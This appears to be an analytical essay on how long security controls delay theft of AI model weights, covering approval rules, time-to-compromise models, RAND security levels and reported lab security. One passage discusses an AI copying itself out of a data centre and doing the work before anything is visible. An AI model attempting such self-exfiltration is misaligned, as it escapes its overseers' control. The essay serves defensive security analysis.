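To stop the attack, Twitter severely limited or revoked its employees' access to internal systems. It also temporarily prevented many account holders from tweeting or changing their passwords. Afterwards it gave fewer employees access to its internal tools and introduced physical security keys for logging in. Twitter warned users that the extra protection would slow its handling of support requests and reported tweets.

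### Two-person approval

Saltzer and Schroeder explain that requiring two keys is appealing because no single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to defeat the protection. They credit the computer scientist Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that the idea applies to computers.

Schwartau gives a rough example in which each of a company's two administrators has a 0.9 probability of being trustworthy. If either can act alone, the company is safe only when both are trustworthy, so the probability of safety is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is worse than with one administrator. If both must agree, the company is in danger only when both are untrustworthy, so the probability of safety rises to 1 − (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.99. As with layers of software, this calculation assumes that the two are independent, and it fails if one convincing story would fool both.

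Drift had a rule like this. Any action needed approval from two of the five members of its security council. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* recounts that the attackers tricked two members into unknowingly approving a transfer of control in advance. Ordinary approvals on that system expire after roughly 90 seconds, but these stayed valid indefinitely. In a statement quoted by Garcia (2026), the company described what followed as a "rapid takeover" of the council's powers. The attackers already had both approvals by then, so the rule caused no delay on the day.

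An approval is therefore a better control if it expires quickly and the people who give it can see exactly what they are approving. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing the two-person rule with cryptography that splits a secret between two people, so that neither can act alone even with full access to the machines. An attacker then can't skip the second person, but that person can still approve a request carelessly.

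The same rule can also delay the defender. NIST advises organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response, in guidance that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce. If cutting the connection requires a second approver who takes 25 minutes to reach, a developer that would otherwise have stopped a theft of weights with 20 minutes to spare will act too late.

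Schwartau suggests letting one administrator's action take effect at once, then giving a second administrator a set time to approve it. This saves time, he notes, but increases exposure during the wait. The compromise seems sensible for cutting a connection, since the second person can always restore it. It would be a bad rule for releasing model weights, because nobody can call back a copy. A developer could therefore let one person close access but require two to open it.

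### Software controls with a real delay

The contrast with physical barriers is easy to exaggerate. A vault door rated for ten minutes still opens in seconds for an insider who knows the combination, and a few software controls do impose a calculable delay.

Strong encryption is the clearest case. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A billion computers that each tried a billion keys per second would need about ten trillion years to go through them all, far longer than any steel door would last against an attack.

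However, this figure assumes that the attacker has no faster method than guessing. A mathematical discovery could suddenly provide one, much as a newly found flaw does for other software. The attacker may also steal the key. And a chip has to decrypt a model's weights to run it, so a readable copy exists somewhere whenever the model is running. Thiergart and colleagues want decryption to happen only inside the AI chip, with protection against tampering, but they report that current commercial chips don't fully meet their requirements.

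Enforced waiting periods are simpler. Some companies send cryptocurrency only to pre-approved addresses, and adding a new one can take a day or more, as IT World Canada notes. Even a thief with a stolen login and a convincing pretext has to wait. The delay helps only if someone reads a notice about the new address and can cancel the request. Otherwise, the thief can add the address months before the theft. The control also fails if the thief can use the same stolen account to shorten the wait.

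A network with no outside connection forces a remote attacker to find some other way in. Schwartau accepts that it is about as secure as a network can be, but thinks isolation defeats the purpose of having a network. That objection is weaker for model weights, which only a few machines need to read. In the isolated network that Thiergart and colleagues propose, data leaving a weight enclave faster than a set rate has to travel on encrypted physical media. A thief who wants all the weights quickly would then have to carry drives past guards and through interlocking doors, and engineers can measure those delays in minutes.

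Isolation is rarely complete, though. Training data still has to come in from outside, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against the most capable states.

| | Physical controls | Software controls | Organisational controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of delay | Cutting, climbing and carrying at the site | Mostly finding a flaw, often before the attack; during it, guessing keys, waiting periods and transfer limits | Deceiving, bribing or waiting for a person |
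| Whether delays add | Usually, if the intruder must pass one barrier before starting on the next | Only if each layer needs a different flaw and the layers share no administrator or component | Only if each person checks separately and approvals expire |
| How failure shows | Damage, noise and often an alarm, but very little if the intruder has a key | Often only in logs, which the intruder may be able to change | The request looks normal, unless an employee becomes suspicious and reports it |
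| How to test it | Time an attack on an identical barrier | Hire people to attack it; the result applies to that version and those attackers | Stage deceptions and drills; the result varies with the person and the hour |

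## Mathematical models of time to compromise

Researchers have tried to calculate how long an attack on software takes because nobody can time one the way a laboratory times an attack on a door. The time to compromise is the time from the start of an attack on a system until the attacker gains the access they want. Researchers treat it as a random quantity and estimate its average from experiments, lists of known flaws and expert judgement. The evidence for these estimates is much weaker than the evidence for a safe's rating, although they look just as precise.

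### An experiment with student attackers

Some of the earliest data came from an experiment described in *Security intrusion process* (1997), in which researchers invited undergraduates to attack a distributed computer system and recorded their activities. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, used data from intrusion experiments to divide an attack into three phases. In the learning phase, attackers seldom succeed, and a breach is mostly luck. In the standard attack phase, they succeed far more often. In the innovative phase, they have run out of standard attacks and have to invent new ones, and success becomes rare again.

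In the standard phase, the times between breaches fitted an exponential distribution. An attacker who follows this distribution has the same chance of success in the next hour whether they have just started or have been trying all week. If the average time is m, the chance of success within a time t is

**P(success within t) = 1 − e^(−t/m)**

If the average time to compromise is four hours, for example, the attacker has a 22% chance of succeeding in the first hour and a 37% chance of not having succeeded after four hours.

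Engineers use the same distribution for parts that fail at random, so Jonsson and Olovsson suggested that reliability mathematics might work for security too. But their three phases imply that the chance of success is steady only in the middle phase. An attacker who has already done the learning starts in that phase, so the slow first phase doesn't protect against a fast attack.

### The Idaho model

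In April 2005, a team at the US government's Idaho National Laboratory had to estimate how much a security upgrade had reduced the risk to a small industrial control system. None of the methods they reviewed would estimate how long an attack would take, so they developed their own. *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2005) gives a formula for the time an attacker needs to gain a given level of access to one machine.

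The formula covers three situations. The attacker may already have an exploit (a working way to use a flaw, usually a piece of code) for one of the machine's known flaws. Or the machine may have known flaws for which the attacker still has to find or write an exploit. Or none of the known flaws may be any use, so that the attacker has to discover a new one or wait until somebody else does. The average time to compromise is

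**T = t₁P + t₂(1 − P)(1 − u) + t₃(1 − P)u**

Here t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the average times in the three situations. P is the chance that the attacker has an exploit at hand, and u is the chance that none of the known flaws is usable by an attacker of that skill. T is therefore an average of the three times, weighted by how likely each situation is. The two chances are

**P = 1 − e^(−Vm/k)** and **u = (1 − a)^V**

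where V is the number of known flaws on the machine, m is the number of exploits the attacker has ready, k is the number of known flaws in the world, and a is the share of flaws that an attacker of that skill can use.

McQueen and colleagues set t₁ at one day. For t₂ they multiply 5.8 days by the average number of flaws the attacker has to try before finding a usable one. If A of the V flaws are usable, that number works out at (V + 1)/(A + 1), which is one for an expert who can use them all. For t₃ they use

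**t₃ = (1/a − 0.5) × 30.42 + 5.8 days**

A new flaw appears every 30.42 days on average, and 1/a of them must appear before the attacker can use one. McQueen and colleagues subtract half an interval because the attacker starts, on average, midway between two discoveries, and they add 5.8 days for getting an exploit.

| Quantity | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits ready (m) | Novice 50, beginner 150, intermediate 250, expert 450 | A public website offered 50 easy exploits; the team assumed the rest |
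| Known flaws in the world (k) | 9,447 | A public database of flaws |
| Share of flaws usable (a) | 15%, 30%, 55%, 100% | The team's expert judged a sample of 20 flaws |
| Time with an exploit at hand | 8 hours, counted as one day | A "somewhat arbitrary" choice between about 4 hours for pairs of amateurs in Jonsson's experiments and another researcher's "few days" |
| Time to get an exploit | 5.8 days | Average gap between the announcement of a flaw and the release of exploit code, from a 2004 industry report |
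| Time between new flaws | 30.42 days | Data on flaws found in operating systems |

The most exposed machine in the control system had 19 known flaws. For an expert, P = 1 − e^(−19 × 450/9,447), or about 0.60. An expert can use every flaw, so u is zero and t₂ is 5.8 days:

**T = 1 × 0.60 + 5.8 × 0.40 ≈ 2.9 days**

After the upgrade, the machine still had 11 flaws, and the same calculation gives 3.8 days. With no known flaws, the figure would be 21 days, most of it spent waiting for a new flaw. A scanning tool found 86% fewer serious holes across the whole system after the upgrade, so counting holes would make the upgrade look much more effective than the time estimate for this machine does.

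The formula also reproduces the published figures for intermediate attackers and comes close for beginners, but not for novices. McQueen and colleagues report 55.5 days for a novice facing 19 flaws, but their formula gives about 34.

A more serious problem for modeling a fast attack is that most of the 2.9 days is preparation, such as studying, adjusting or writing an exploit, which the attacker can finish before touching the target. T is therefore closer to the attacker's preparation time than to the delay in the timing condition, which might be seconds.

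### From one machine to a whole route

An attacker usually has to get through several steps. *Quantitative Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation Methodology for a Small SCADA Control System* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2006) represents these steps in a "compromise graph". Each point on the graph is a stage of the attack, such as having administrator access to a particular machine, and each arrow is a step, labelled with the average time it takes. The analyst then looks for the route with the shortest total time.

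An expert who wanted to control the plant's equipment would need 5.9 days by the shortest route: one day for reconnaissance, 2.9 days to break into the most exposed machine and two days to send harmful commands. The upgrade raised the total to about 6.8 days. McQueen and colleagues assume, partly to keep the formula simple, that risk is inversely proportional to time, so the expert's chance of success falls by about 13%. They chose the times for reconnaissance and for sending commands "somewhat arbitrarily", and those two steps make up about half of the original total.

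Adding up averages along the shortest route also overestimates the time to compromise. Suppose there are two independent routes, and the time to get through each is exponentially distributed with an average of 40 hours. This method gives 40 hours, but attackers who work on both routes at once get through one of them in 20 hours on average.

*Estimating a System's Mean Time-to-Compromise* (Leversage and Byres, 2008) divides a network into zones and describes the attacker's movements with Markov chains, borrowing from biologists' models of predator behavior. A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them, in which the next move depends only on the current state. With these chains, an analyst can include the attacker's setbacks in the model.

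In an invented example, an attacker in the outer zone has a 25% chance each day of getting into the inner zone. Once there, they have a 20% chance each day of reaching the target, and the defender has a 10% chance of throwing them back out. If O and I are the average numbers of days left from the outer and inner zones, then

**O = 1 + 0.75 × O + 0.25 × I**

**I = 1 + 0.7 × I + 0.1 × O**

The solution is I = 7 and O = 11. Without the defender's efforts the attack would take nine days on average, so throwing the attacker out adds two days. The attacker still has a 5% chance of reaching the target in two days. The calculation also leaves out learning by the attacker. Someone who has been inside once probably gets back in faster, and modeling that would require extra states.

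### Attackers who choose their steps

The models so far give every attacker of the same skill the same behaviour. LeMay, Ford and colleagues, in *Model-based Security Metrics using ADversary VIew Security Evaluation (ADVISE)*, simulate attackers who want different things. For each possible step, the analyst enters how long it takes, what it costs, what access or skill it requires, and the chances of success and detection. The simulated attacker then picks the step with the highest score:

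**attractiveness = w₁ × cost score + w₂ × payoff score + w₃ × detection score**

Cheap or stealthy steps get high scores. The attacker can look several steps ahead and can decide to do nothing.

LeMay and colleagues assign a state attacker weights of 0.01 for cost, 0.40 for payoff and 0.59 for avoiding detection. They assign a terrorist group weights of 0.05, 0.80 and 0.15. Suppose a quiet step scores 0.3 for payoff and 0.9 for avoiding detection, while a loud step scores 0.8 and 0.2. If both cost the same, cost can be left out of the comparison. The state then scores the quiet step at 0.65 and the loud one at 0.44, so it chooses the quiet one. The terrorist group scores them at 0.38 and 0.67, so it chooses the loud one.

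In the case study, five kinds of attacker had 500 simulated minutes to attack two designs for an industrial control network. One design moved a database of plant records into a buffer zone between the office network and the control network. This slowed the state attacker and deterred the lone hacker and the ordinary disgruntled employee altogether. It made no difference to the disgruntled administrator, who had the skills to get in anyway, or to the terrorists, who were targeting a different machine.

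The study's model of a state attacker fits a slow intruder well. An analyst modeling a fast attack by the same state would have to give much less weight to detection. Otherwise the simulated attacker would keep choosing the route less likely to be detected, and the design would look safer than it is.

Attackers also change their approach when an attempt fails. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, 2026) gives the best strategy for an attacker who can switch between controls at any point, where each control allows a limited number of tries before it locks. The defender has a fixed total delay to spread over the controls, because delay also slows down legitimate users. An attacker who succeeds after time T gets a reward of e^(−λT), so faster attacks earn more. This reward equals the chance of finishing undetected if the defender detects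 attackers at a constant rate λ.

In one example, an attacker can take a slow, certain route that lasts 2.5 units of time, or spend one unit getting past a barrier that opens 20 quick options, each of which takes 0.1 units and works 10% of the time. An analyst who draws these options as 20 separate routes, each with its own first barrier, will conclude that the slow route is best, with a value of 0.082. But the attacker only has to pass the barrier once, so the best strategy is worth 0.177, more than twice as much. Stealing an administrator's account could be a shared first step of this kind.

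### When to use a stored exploit

Fast attacks depend on exploits that the attacker has prepared in advance. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) examines when an attacker should use such an exploit. Using it may reveal it, but if the attacker waits, someone may fix the flaw first.

They describe an exploit by two probabilities. Stealth (S) is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker uses it now, and persistence (P) is the chance that it will still work next year if they don't. The attacker knows how much is at stake today but not in future years, and uses the exploit once the stakes reach some threshold. The value of the exploit is then

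**V = qG / [(1 − wP) + qw(P − S)]**

where q is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, G is the average gain when they do, and w discounts the future (Axelrod and Iliev use 0.9). The attacker picks the threshold that makes V largest. Waiting pays when stealth is low, persistence is high and a few rare occasions matter far more than the rest.

A conspicuous theft of model weights would probably use up the exploit, so S can be set to zero. Suppose the stakes each year are equally likely to be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. With a persistence of 0.9, the attacker does best by waiting for stakes of at least 16, which come up one year in three. With a persistence of 0.3, the best threshold falls to 4, which the stakes reach two years in three.

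Persistence may well be falling. Axelrod and Iliev thought it was close to 1 for some exploits, because other people had independently rediscovered only about 3–5% of the flaws found in two web browsers over three years. AI models that search for flaws should make rediscovery much more common. Axelrod and Iliev's model implies that more searching makes each exploit less valuable but also leads attackers to use it sooner. A developer could therefore see more attacks while its software is getting safer.

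The model also suggests that a year without attacks is not necessarily reassuring, because an attacker may already have a working exploit and be waiting until the stakes are higher. For an AI developer, that might be when it completes an unusually capable AI model.

Axelrod and Iliev compare the model with four cases. The Stuxnet worm, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, relied on four previously unknown flaws, so it probably had low persistence, and the attackers seem to have used it promptly. Iran's attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco reached 30,000 workstations and was far from stealthy, but the stakes may have justified using it at once. They think China's cyber espionage also fits the model, if China expected its exploits to expire soon or to go unnoticed. The fourth case is China's halt of rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, an economic move that seems too early under the model.

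These matches are weak evidence, because Axelrod and Iliev judged the stakes and probabilities after the fact. A writer on a University of Kent blog complained that the model requires people to guess at probabilities and measure things that can't be measured. That criticism seems fair for any particular threshold the model produces. The claim that attackers use exploits sooner when they expect to lose them is more believable, since it doesn't depend on exact numbers.

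### Twenty attackers at once

Suppose a developer needs four hours to detect and stop an intruder, and a model gives an average of 40 hours for the step that the intruder has to complete. A tenfold margin sounds comfortable. But if the time is exponential, the chance that the intruder finishes within four hours is

**1 − e^(−4/40) ≈ 0.095**

so the developer loses about one time in ten. If 20 attackers work independently and any one success is enough, the chance becomes

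**1 − e^(−20 × 4/40) = 1 − e^(−2) ≈ 0.86**

With 20 attackers instead of one, the average time to the first success falls from 40 hours to two. To keep the chance of losing to 1%, the developer would need a step that takes each attacker about 400 hours on average if there is one attacker, or about 8,000 hours if there are 20. Hiring 20 skilled people is hard, but running 20 copies of an AI agent mostly takes more computing power.

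However, attackers facing the same obstacle do not succeed or fail independently. If the software has no flaw that this kind of attacker can find, all 20 fail. Copies of one AI model will also tend to try the same approaches, and one clumsy attempt may lead the defender to close the account that the others were using. Suppose 15% of systems contain a flaw that each attacker has a two-in-three chance of finding within four hours, and the rest contain no flaw that anyone could find that quickly. A single attacker succeeds 10% of the time, much as before, but a group of 20 succeeds only 15% of the time.

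Cooperation, however, shortens the search. If checking every possible location would take one attacker 80 hours, and the flaw is equally likely to be in any of them, that attacker needs 40 hours on average to find it. Twenty attackers who divide the locations evenly will always find it within four hours.

Every row of this table has the same 40-hour average for one attacker.

| What the 40 hours consist of | One attacker succeeds within 4 hours | At least one of 20 succeeds within 4 hours |
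|---|---|---|
| Ten tasks in a row, each exponential with a four-hour average; attackers work separately | 0.00001% | 0.0002% |
| A search through 80 hours of possibilities, which the attackers divide up | 5% | 100% |
| One exponential step; attackers are independent | 9.5% | 86% |
| A step in which success tends to come early or very late (a Weibull distribution with shape 0.6); attackers are independent | 27% | 99.8% |
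| A step that is quick only if the system happens to contain an easy flaw | 10% | 15% |

A defender who knows only the average can't tell these cases apart, even though the chance of losing to 20 attackers ranges from almost zero to certainty. EASI uses both the mean and the spread of each time, but a bell curve would also fit some of these rows poorly.

Researchers studying AI agents face a similar problem. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) discusses how an agent's risk of failure changes during a long task. In 2025, Ord proposed that the risk is constant for each minute a human would need, which gives an exponential curve. Later analyses fitted Weibull curves, with shape parameters between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and Ord concluded that the risk probably falls as the task goes on. But the measured risk can also fall because tasks differ in difficulty. Agents tend to fail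 the hard tasks early, so those still working later are mostly on easier ones.

Those studies measure failure at tasks rather than success at breaking in, so their numbers are unsuitable for an attack model. Modeling attacks raises the same difficulty, though. If an agent gets past 10% of a developer's controls, it may have a 10% chance against each control, or it may always beat one control in ten and never beat the others. Running more copies would help a lot in the first case but not in the second. Repeated runs against the same control would show which is true, but a single run against each of many controls would not.

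### How far to trust the models

McQueen and colleagues say they haven't validated their estimates. They also say that one of their assumptions, that exploits are spread evenly over all flaws, is incorrect. Attackers are more likely to have exploits for widely used software.

Other researchers have tried to improve the formula. *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* (2018) corrects several mathematical shortcomings, adds information about each flaw and replaces the four skill levels with a continuous scale. It reports more realistic predictions using a national database of flaws. *Estimating the Time-To-Compromise of Exploiting Industrial Control System Vulnerabilities* (Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt, 2022) updates the parameters for industrial systems and compares the results with earlier research. Their follow-up, *Estimating Time-To-Compromise for Industrial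 Control System Attack Techniques Through Vulnerability Data* (2023), estimates times for individual attack techniques. Agreement with earlier research is reassuring, but it can't show that real attackers take that long if the earlier figures were also estimates.

Holm, Ekstedt and Andersson (2012), in *Empirical Analysis of System-Level Vulnerability Metrics through Actual Attacks*, used real attacks, which is the right kind of test, but they examined ways of combining the severity scores of individual flaws into one score for a system. Another model, CySeMoL, was compared with security professionals' judgement and with case studies, according to the review *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026). The review adds that experts build most models of this family by hand, so the models reflect what those experts believe.

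Some researchers have criticised the use of the exponential distribution and the assumption of independence. In *A New Approach to Modeling and Analyzing Security of Networked Systems*, Da, Xu and Xu (2014) model each computer's risk of compromise as depending on how many of its neighbours are already compromised. They find that networks with very strong or very weak defences are easier to analyse than those in between, where most companies probably fall.

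AI has made most of the Idaho constants obsolete. The 5.8 days for getting an exploit and the 30 days between new flaws reflect how fast people worked around 2004. Under the four skill levels, an attacker who can't write exploits has to manage without them, but a novice can now ask an AI model to write one. The formula also adds an eight-hour working day to 5.8 calendar days as if they were the same unit, which matters more for an attacker that works around the clock.

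Recent models fill only part of the gap. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) builds attack graphs from AI agents' logs and uses game theory to find the best strategies for attacker and defender. In one example, the defender can hold the attacker's chance of success to about 3.5%. This method removes some of the work of building a model by hand, but it doesn't estimate how long an attack would take.

*Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) does account for time, by converting the probability that someone exploits a flaw within a certain period into a daily rate. If the rate stays constant, a 10% chance over 30 days becomes 27% over 90 days. The rate may also fall as a flaw gets older. This helps a company decide what to fix first, but it concerns when an attack comes, while a developer already under attack needs to know how long the attack will last.

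The older models are still useful for comparing two designs, because errors that affect both designs equally cancel out. Suppose AI cuts the time to use a ready exploit to one hour and the time to get a new one to five hours. The expert in the Idaho example would then need about 2.6 hours before the upgrade and 3.4 hours after it, instead of 2.9 and 3.8 days. In both cases, the upgrade adds roughly 30% to the time.

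The comparison fails if AI speeds up some steps much more than others. If getting a new exploit also took only one hour, the expert would need one hour whether there were 19 flaws or 11, so removing eight flaws would gain the defender no time.

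## Security levels and expert forecasts

People who work on AI security mostly rely on expert judgement and rarely use formulas like these. Their usual scale comes from RAND, which sorts attackers into five classes and describes a level of defence to match each.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND groups attack operations into five classes, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5). A system is at security level 3 (SL3) if it can probably thwart an OC3 operation, and the other levels are defined the same way. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a companion to the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, lists the resources that define each class.

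| Class | Typical attacker | People | Budget | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | One | Up to $1,000 | Several days |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making a low-priority attempt | One | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | About 10 | Up to $1 million | Several months |
| OC4 | State hacking groups on a standard operation | About 100 | Up to $10 million | About a year |
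| OC5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | About 1,000 | Up to $1 billion | Several years |

An OC5 operation can cost a hundred times as much as an OC4 one, so a system at SL4 might stop a $10 million operation but not a $50 million one. RAND is also more cautious about SL5. It says systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" their attackers, but describes an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them.

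### How experts scored 38 routes

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six national security officials, before compiling its list of 38 ways to steal model weights. Attackers have already used most of them against real organisations. The list includes a few others because experts thought attackers would probably use them soon, or said attackers had already used them in secret.

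The experts scored each route from 1 to 5 on how likely a single operation using it would be to succeed for each class of attacker. They then commented on draft scores and argued about them in workshops. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND settled on a rough "center of mass" of opinion rather than calculating an average. It disregarded opinions that known attacks contradicted.

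Each security level should include a defence against every route that scores above 1 for the matching class of attacker. Eight routes scored 1 for the three weaker classes and above 1 for states. A developer aiming for SL3 could leave those eight undefended and still meet its target.

The experts had to imagine an average tech company with only SL1 security, and they counted an attack as successful if it brought the thief closer to the weights. Their scores therefore don't measure a developer's chance of losing its weights. A high score for bribery, for example, would mean that the attacker could probably bribe somebody useful, but that person might still be several steps from the weights.

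The experts agreed most about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, and much less about what the best-equipped states can do, for example with large stocks of undisclosed software flaws. So the scores are least reliable for the attackers that worry AI developers most.

They also disagreed about two controls that matter a lot in a fast attack. Some thought limits on outgoing data were extremely useful and would barely affect normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. Some insisted that only a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought that was unnecessary or impossible. For comparison, Dean assumed that about 1,000 employees at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic could work with model weights at the end of 2024.

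### What a security level leaves out

A security level describes how much effort a system can withstand, in people, money and months of work. It doesn't specify how many hours the controls would last once an attack is under way. The year in the definition of OC4 covers the whole operation, so the attackers could spend all but the last hour preparing, or break in during the first week and copy files quietly for the rest of the year.

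Suppose two developers have the same rating, SL4. One has controls that would delay an intruder for ten hours and a team that needs six hours to detect and stop an attack. The other has controls that would last ten minutes and an automatic system that cuts the connection after five. Both satisfy the timing condition, but the first has a margin of four hours and the second has only five minutes.

RAND comes closest to specifying a delay where it recommends two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. More layers should generally mean more delay, but an attacker might get through a layer of software in a month or a second, depending on what they already know.

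Another problem with applying the levels to a fast attack is that, as RAND notes, most of its analysis of states assumes that they want to steal the weights covertly. Avoiding alarms rules out some routes and slows down others, so a thief who doesn't mind being noticed has more options. A developer could therefore deserve its rating against covert theft and still do badly against a fast, open attack.

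Some of the recommended measures help with both. SL2 includes funding and procedures for rapid incident response, with qualified staff available at all times. But "rapid" could mean ten minutes or a day, and that difference determines whether a fast attack succeeds.

### A clock of two months

Dean made the levels more precise by adding a time and a probability. In his version, for example, a developer reaches weights security level 4 if it has a 95% chance of withstanding an OC4 attacker who tries to steal its frontier model's weights in under two months.

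Dean uses a separate scale for research secrets. A developer fails if an attacker gets one kilobyte (a few paragraphs of text) of the most important ten kilobytes of ideas from the past month. He writes that stealing secrets takes about a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights, but his figures of one kilobyte for secrets and two terabytes a month for weights give a factor of about two billion.

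The two-month time limit is an improvement because it makes the forecast specific enough to be proved wrong, but it doesn't show how long the controls would delay an attacker. If the attacker's chance of success stayed constant, a 5% chance in two months would mean an average time to compromise of more than three years. A developer would meet the same standard if 5% of attacks succeeded within an hour and the rest never succeeded, but only in this second case would it need to worry about how quickly its staff respond.

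A 95% chance per attempt also leaves a lot of risk if there are many attempts. States carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year worldwide. If six of them target one developer at level 4, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

**1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26**

Finally, a control that makes the theft take three months would count as a success, even though the thief still gets the model. This is reasonable if a stolen model quickly becomes outdated, but less so if someone could still use a three-month-old model to do serious harm.

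### What security professionals expected

Dean based some of his forecasts on two small polls of people at AI security workshops. The first, in November 2024, had 27 respondents.

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state will most likely steal frontier model weights from an American company before 2030 | 21 | 4 | 2 |
| No company will reach SL5 for its weights without legal pressure and help from the US government | 17 | 5 | 5 |
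| If AI security became the government's top defence priority, with over $100 billion, a whole frontier project could reach SL5 in under six months | 6 | 6 | 15 |

About ten people took part in the second poll, in January 2025. They thought that if a state stole a frontier model in 2027, there was a 47% chance that the US government would find out within a month.

They also gave a 51% chance that a group of 200 top researchers on an American government project would include at least one spy or coerced person, even if the project selected people to avoid this. If each person is equally likely to be compromised, independently of the others, the chance is about 0.36% per person. Dean expected a leading American company to have 2,000 employees with access to important secrets by December 2026. At the same rate, about seven of them would be compromised, whereas Dean forecast 20.

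Another question was how good at hacking an AI system would need to be to copy itself out of an SL4 data centre. The average answer was that it would have to be able to solve problems that take a leading human team about 300 days. This is also a measure of effort, not of how long the controls would delay an attack. An AI system with that ability might work much faster than the humans, and it could do most of the work before anything visible happened.

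People who go to AI security workshops probably worry about theft more than other security professionals do, and ten answers is a very small sample. The polls give a decent idea of what some specialists believed two years ago, but they are weak evidence about how long any particular control would last.

### A theft in under two hours

AI 2027 gives a time for the attack itself. In its scenario, Chinese spies have been inside OpenBrain, the fictional leading American AI company, for years. In February 2027 they are ordered to steal its newest model. They use an insider's administrator access to take the weights in pieces from about 25 servers. The active part of the operation, from the first compromised server to the last piece of the model, takes less than two hours. An AI system that monitors network traffic notices a strange transfer and alerts the company's leaders, who tell the White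 House, but the response doesn't prevent the theft.

Dean puts OpenBrain at level 3 both two months before this theft and two months after it. So in the forecast, a state takes under two hours to steal from a company that would have a 95% chance of holding off a criminal syndicate for two months. The two outcomes are consistent because the state has better tools and years of preparation. But a security level is of little use for estimating delay unless the attacker is at or below that level.

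The two-hour figure is an untested assumption in a story. The stolen model in AI 2027 is about three terabytes, while Dean expected eight terabytes in December 2026 and ten in April 2027. A larger model would take longer to copy, but perhaps not long enough to prevent the theft, because each piece in the story takes only a couple of minutes to leave the building. Much of the two hours is presumably spent getting into the servers and waiting for the right moment, so extra barriers at those stages may delay this attacker most.

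### The forecast for 2026

Dean predicted that in December 2026 the leading American company would be at level 3, or 3.3 on a finer scale. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI and Anthropic are at SL3 or slightly below, so the forecast was close, if a little optimistic. The comparison is inexact because Dean's levels, unlike RAND's, include the two-month time limit.

He was less accurate about how companies would get there. He expected them to have little reason to improve security in 2025, partly because DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models openly, had almost caught up. DeepSeek seems to have had the opposite effect. According to Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting from July 2025, OpenAI sped up its security work after DeepSeek released a competing model that January. The company kept much of its technology on computers with no internet connection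 and blocked other internet connections unless specifically approved.

Dean also thought that restricting high-bandwidth connections out of data centres was the main challenge in reaching level 3, and that companies would have enough reason to do it in 2026. Anthropic already had limits on outgoing data in May 2025, earlier than he expected, but the ratings were no higher than he predicted. One possible explanation is insiders, because a limit on outgoing data doesn't stop an employee from remembering a research secret. Dean gave insiders as the reason that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic were stuck at level 2 in 2024.

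The theft in the story is still two months away. *חשש בארה"ב*, from the Israeli news site ynet, points out that the Financial Times gave no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models. That is only mildly reassuring, since respondents to the January 2025 poll didn't expect news of a theft to come quickly.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

The Financial Times account, published on 4 December 2026, cited security assessments and two people familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters story in Daily Sabah. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they are "not even fully" at SL3. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes her as saying that this is well below what a company needs against a state like China.

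ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports the companies' replies, in which neither disputed the rating. Anthropic agreed that defending against advanced state-backed threats would take more investment, and said that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter that needs cooperation with government. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

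rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's 186-page document, notes that Anthropic still designs its protections to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several undiscovered flaws. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, including itself, meets the higher standard of stopping those attackers too.

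It also predicts that the problem will get harder. The company keeps adding computers from providers whose security varies. Attackers gain from better AI models faster than defenders improve. As developers restrict legitimate access to a model's abilities, for example by checking customers more carefully, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

The August document lists ten controls on the weights, most of them familiar from 2025. One sets a time limit, requiring administrators of cloud systems to log in again every hour. An intruder with a stolen session would have to get past that check at least once during a two-hour theft. The check would barely slow someone who also had the administrator's security key or the administrator's help. Anthropic removed its caveats about six of the ten controls from the public version, and rud.is found no indication of which six. There are good security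 reasons for this, but outsiders can't tell which controls have known weaknesses as a result.

Anthropic's own standard, ASL-3, is easy to confuse with SL3, which covers insider threats. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed ASL-3 to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Previously, it had excluded only insiders who were both. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 without meeting SL3.

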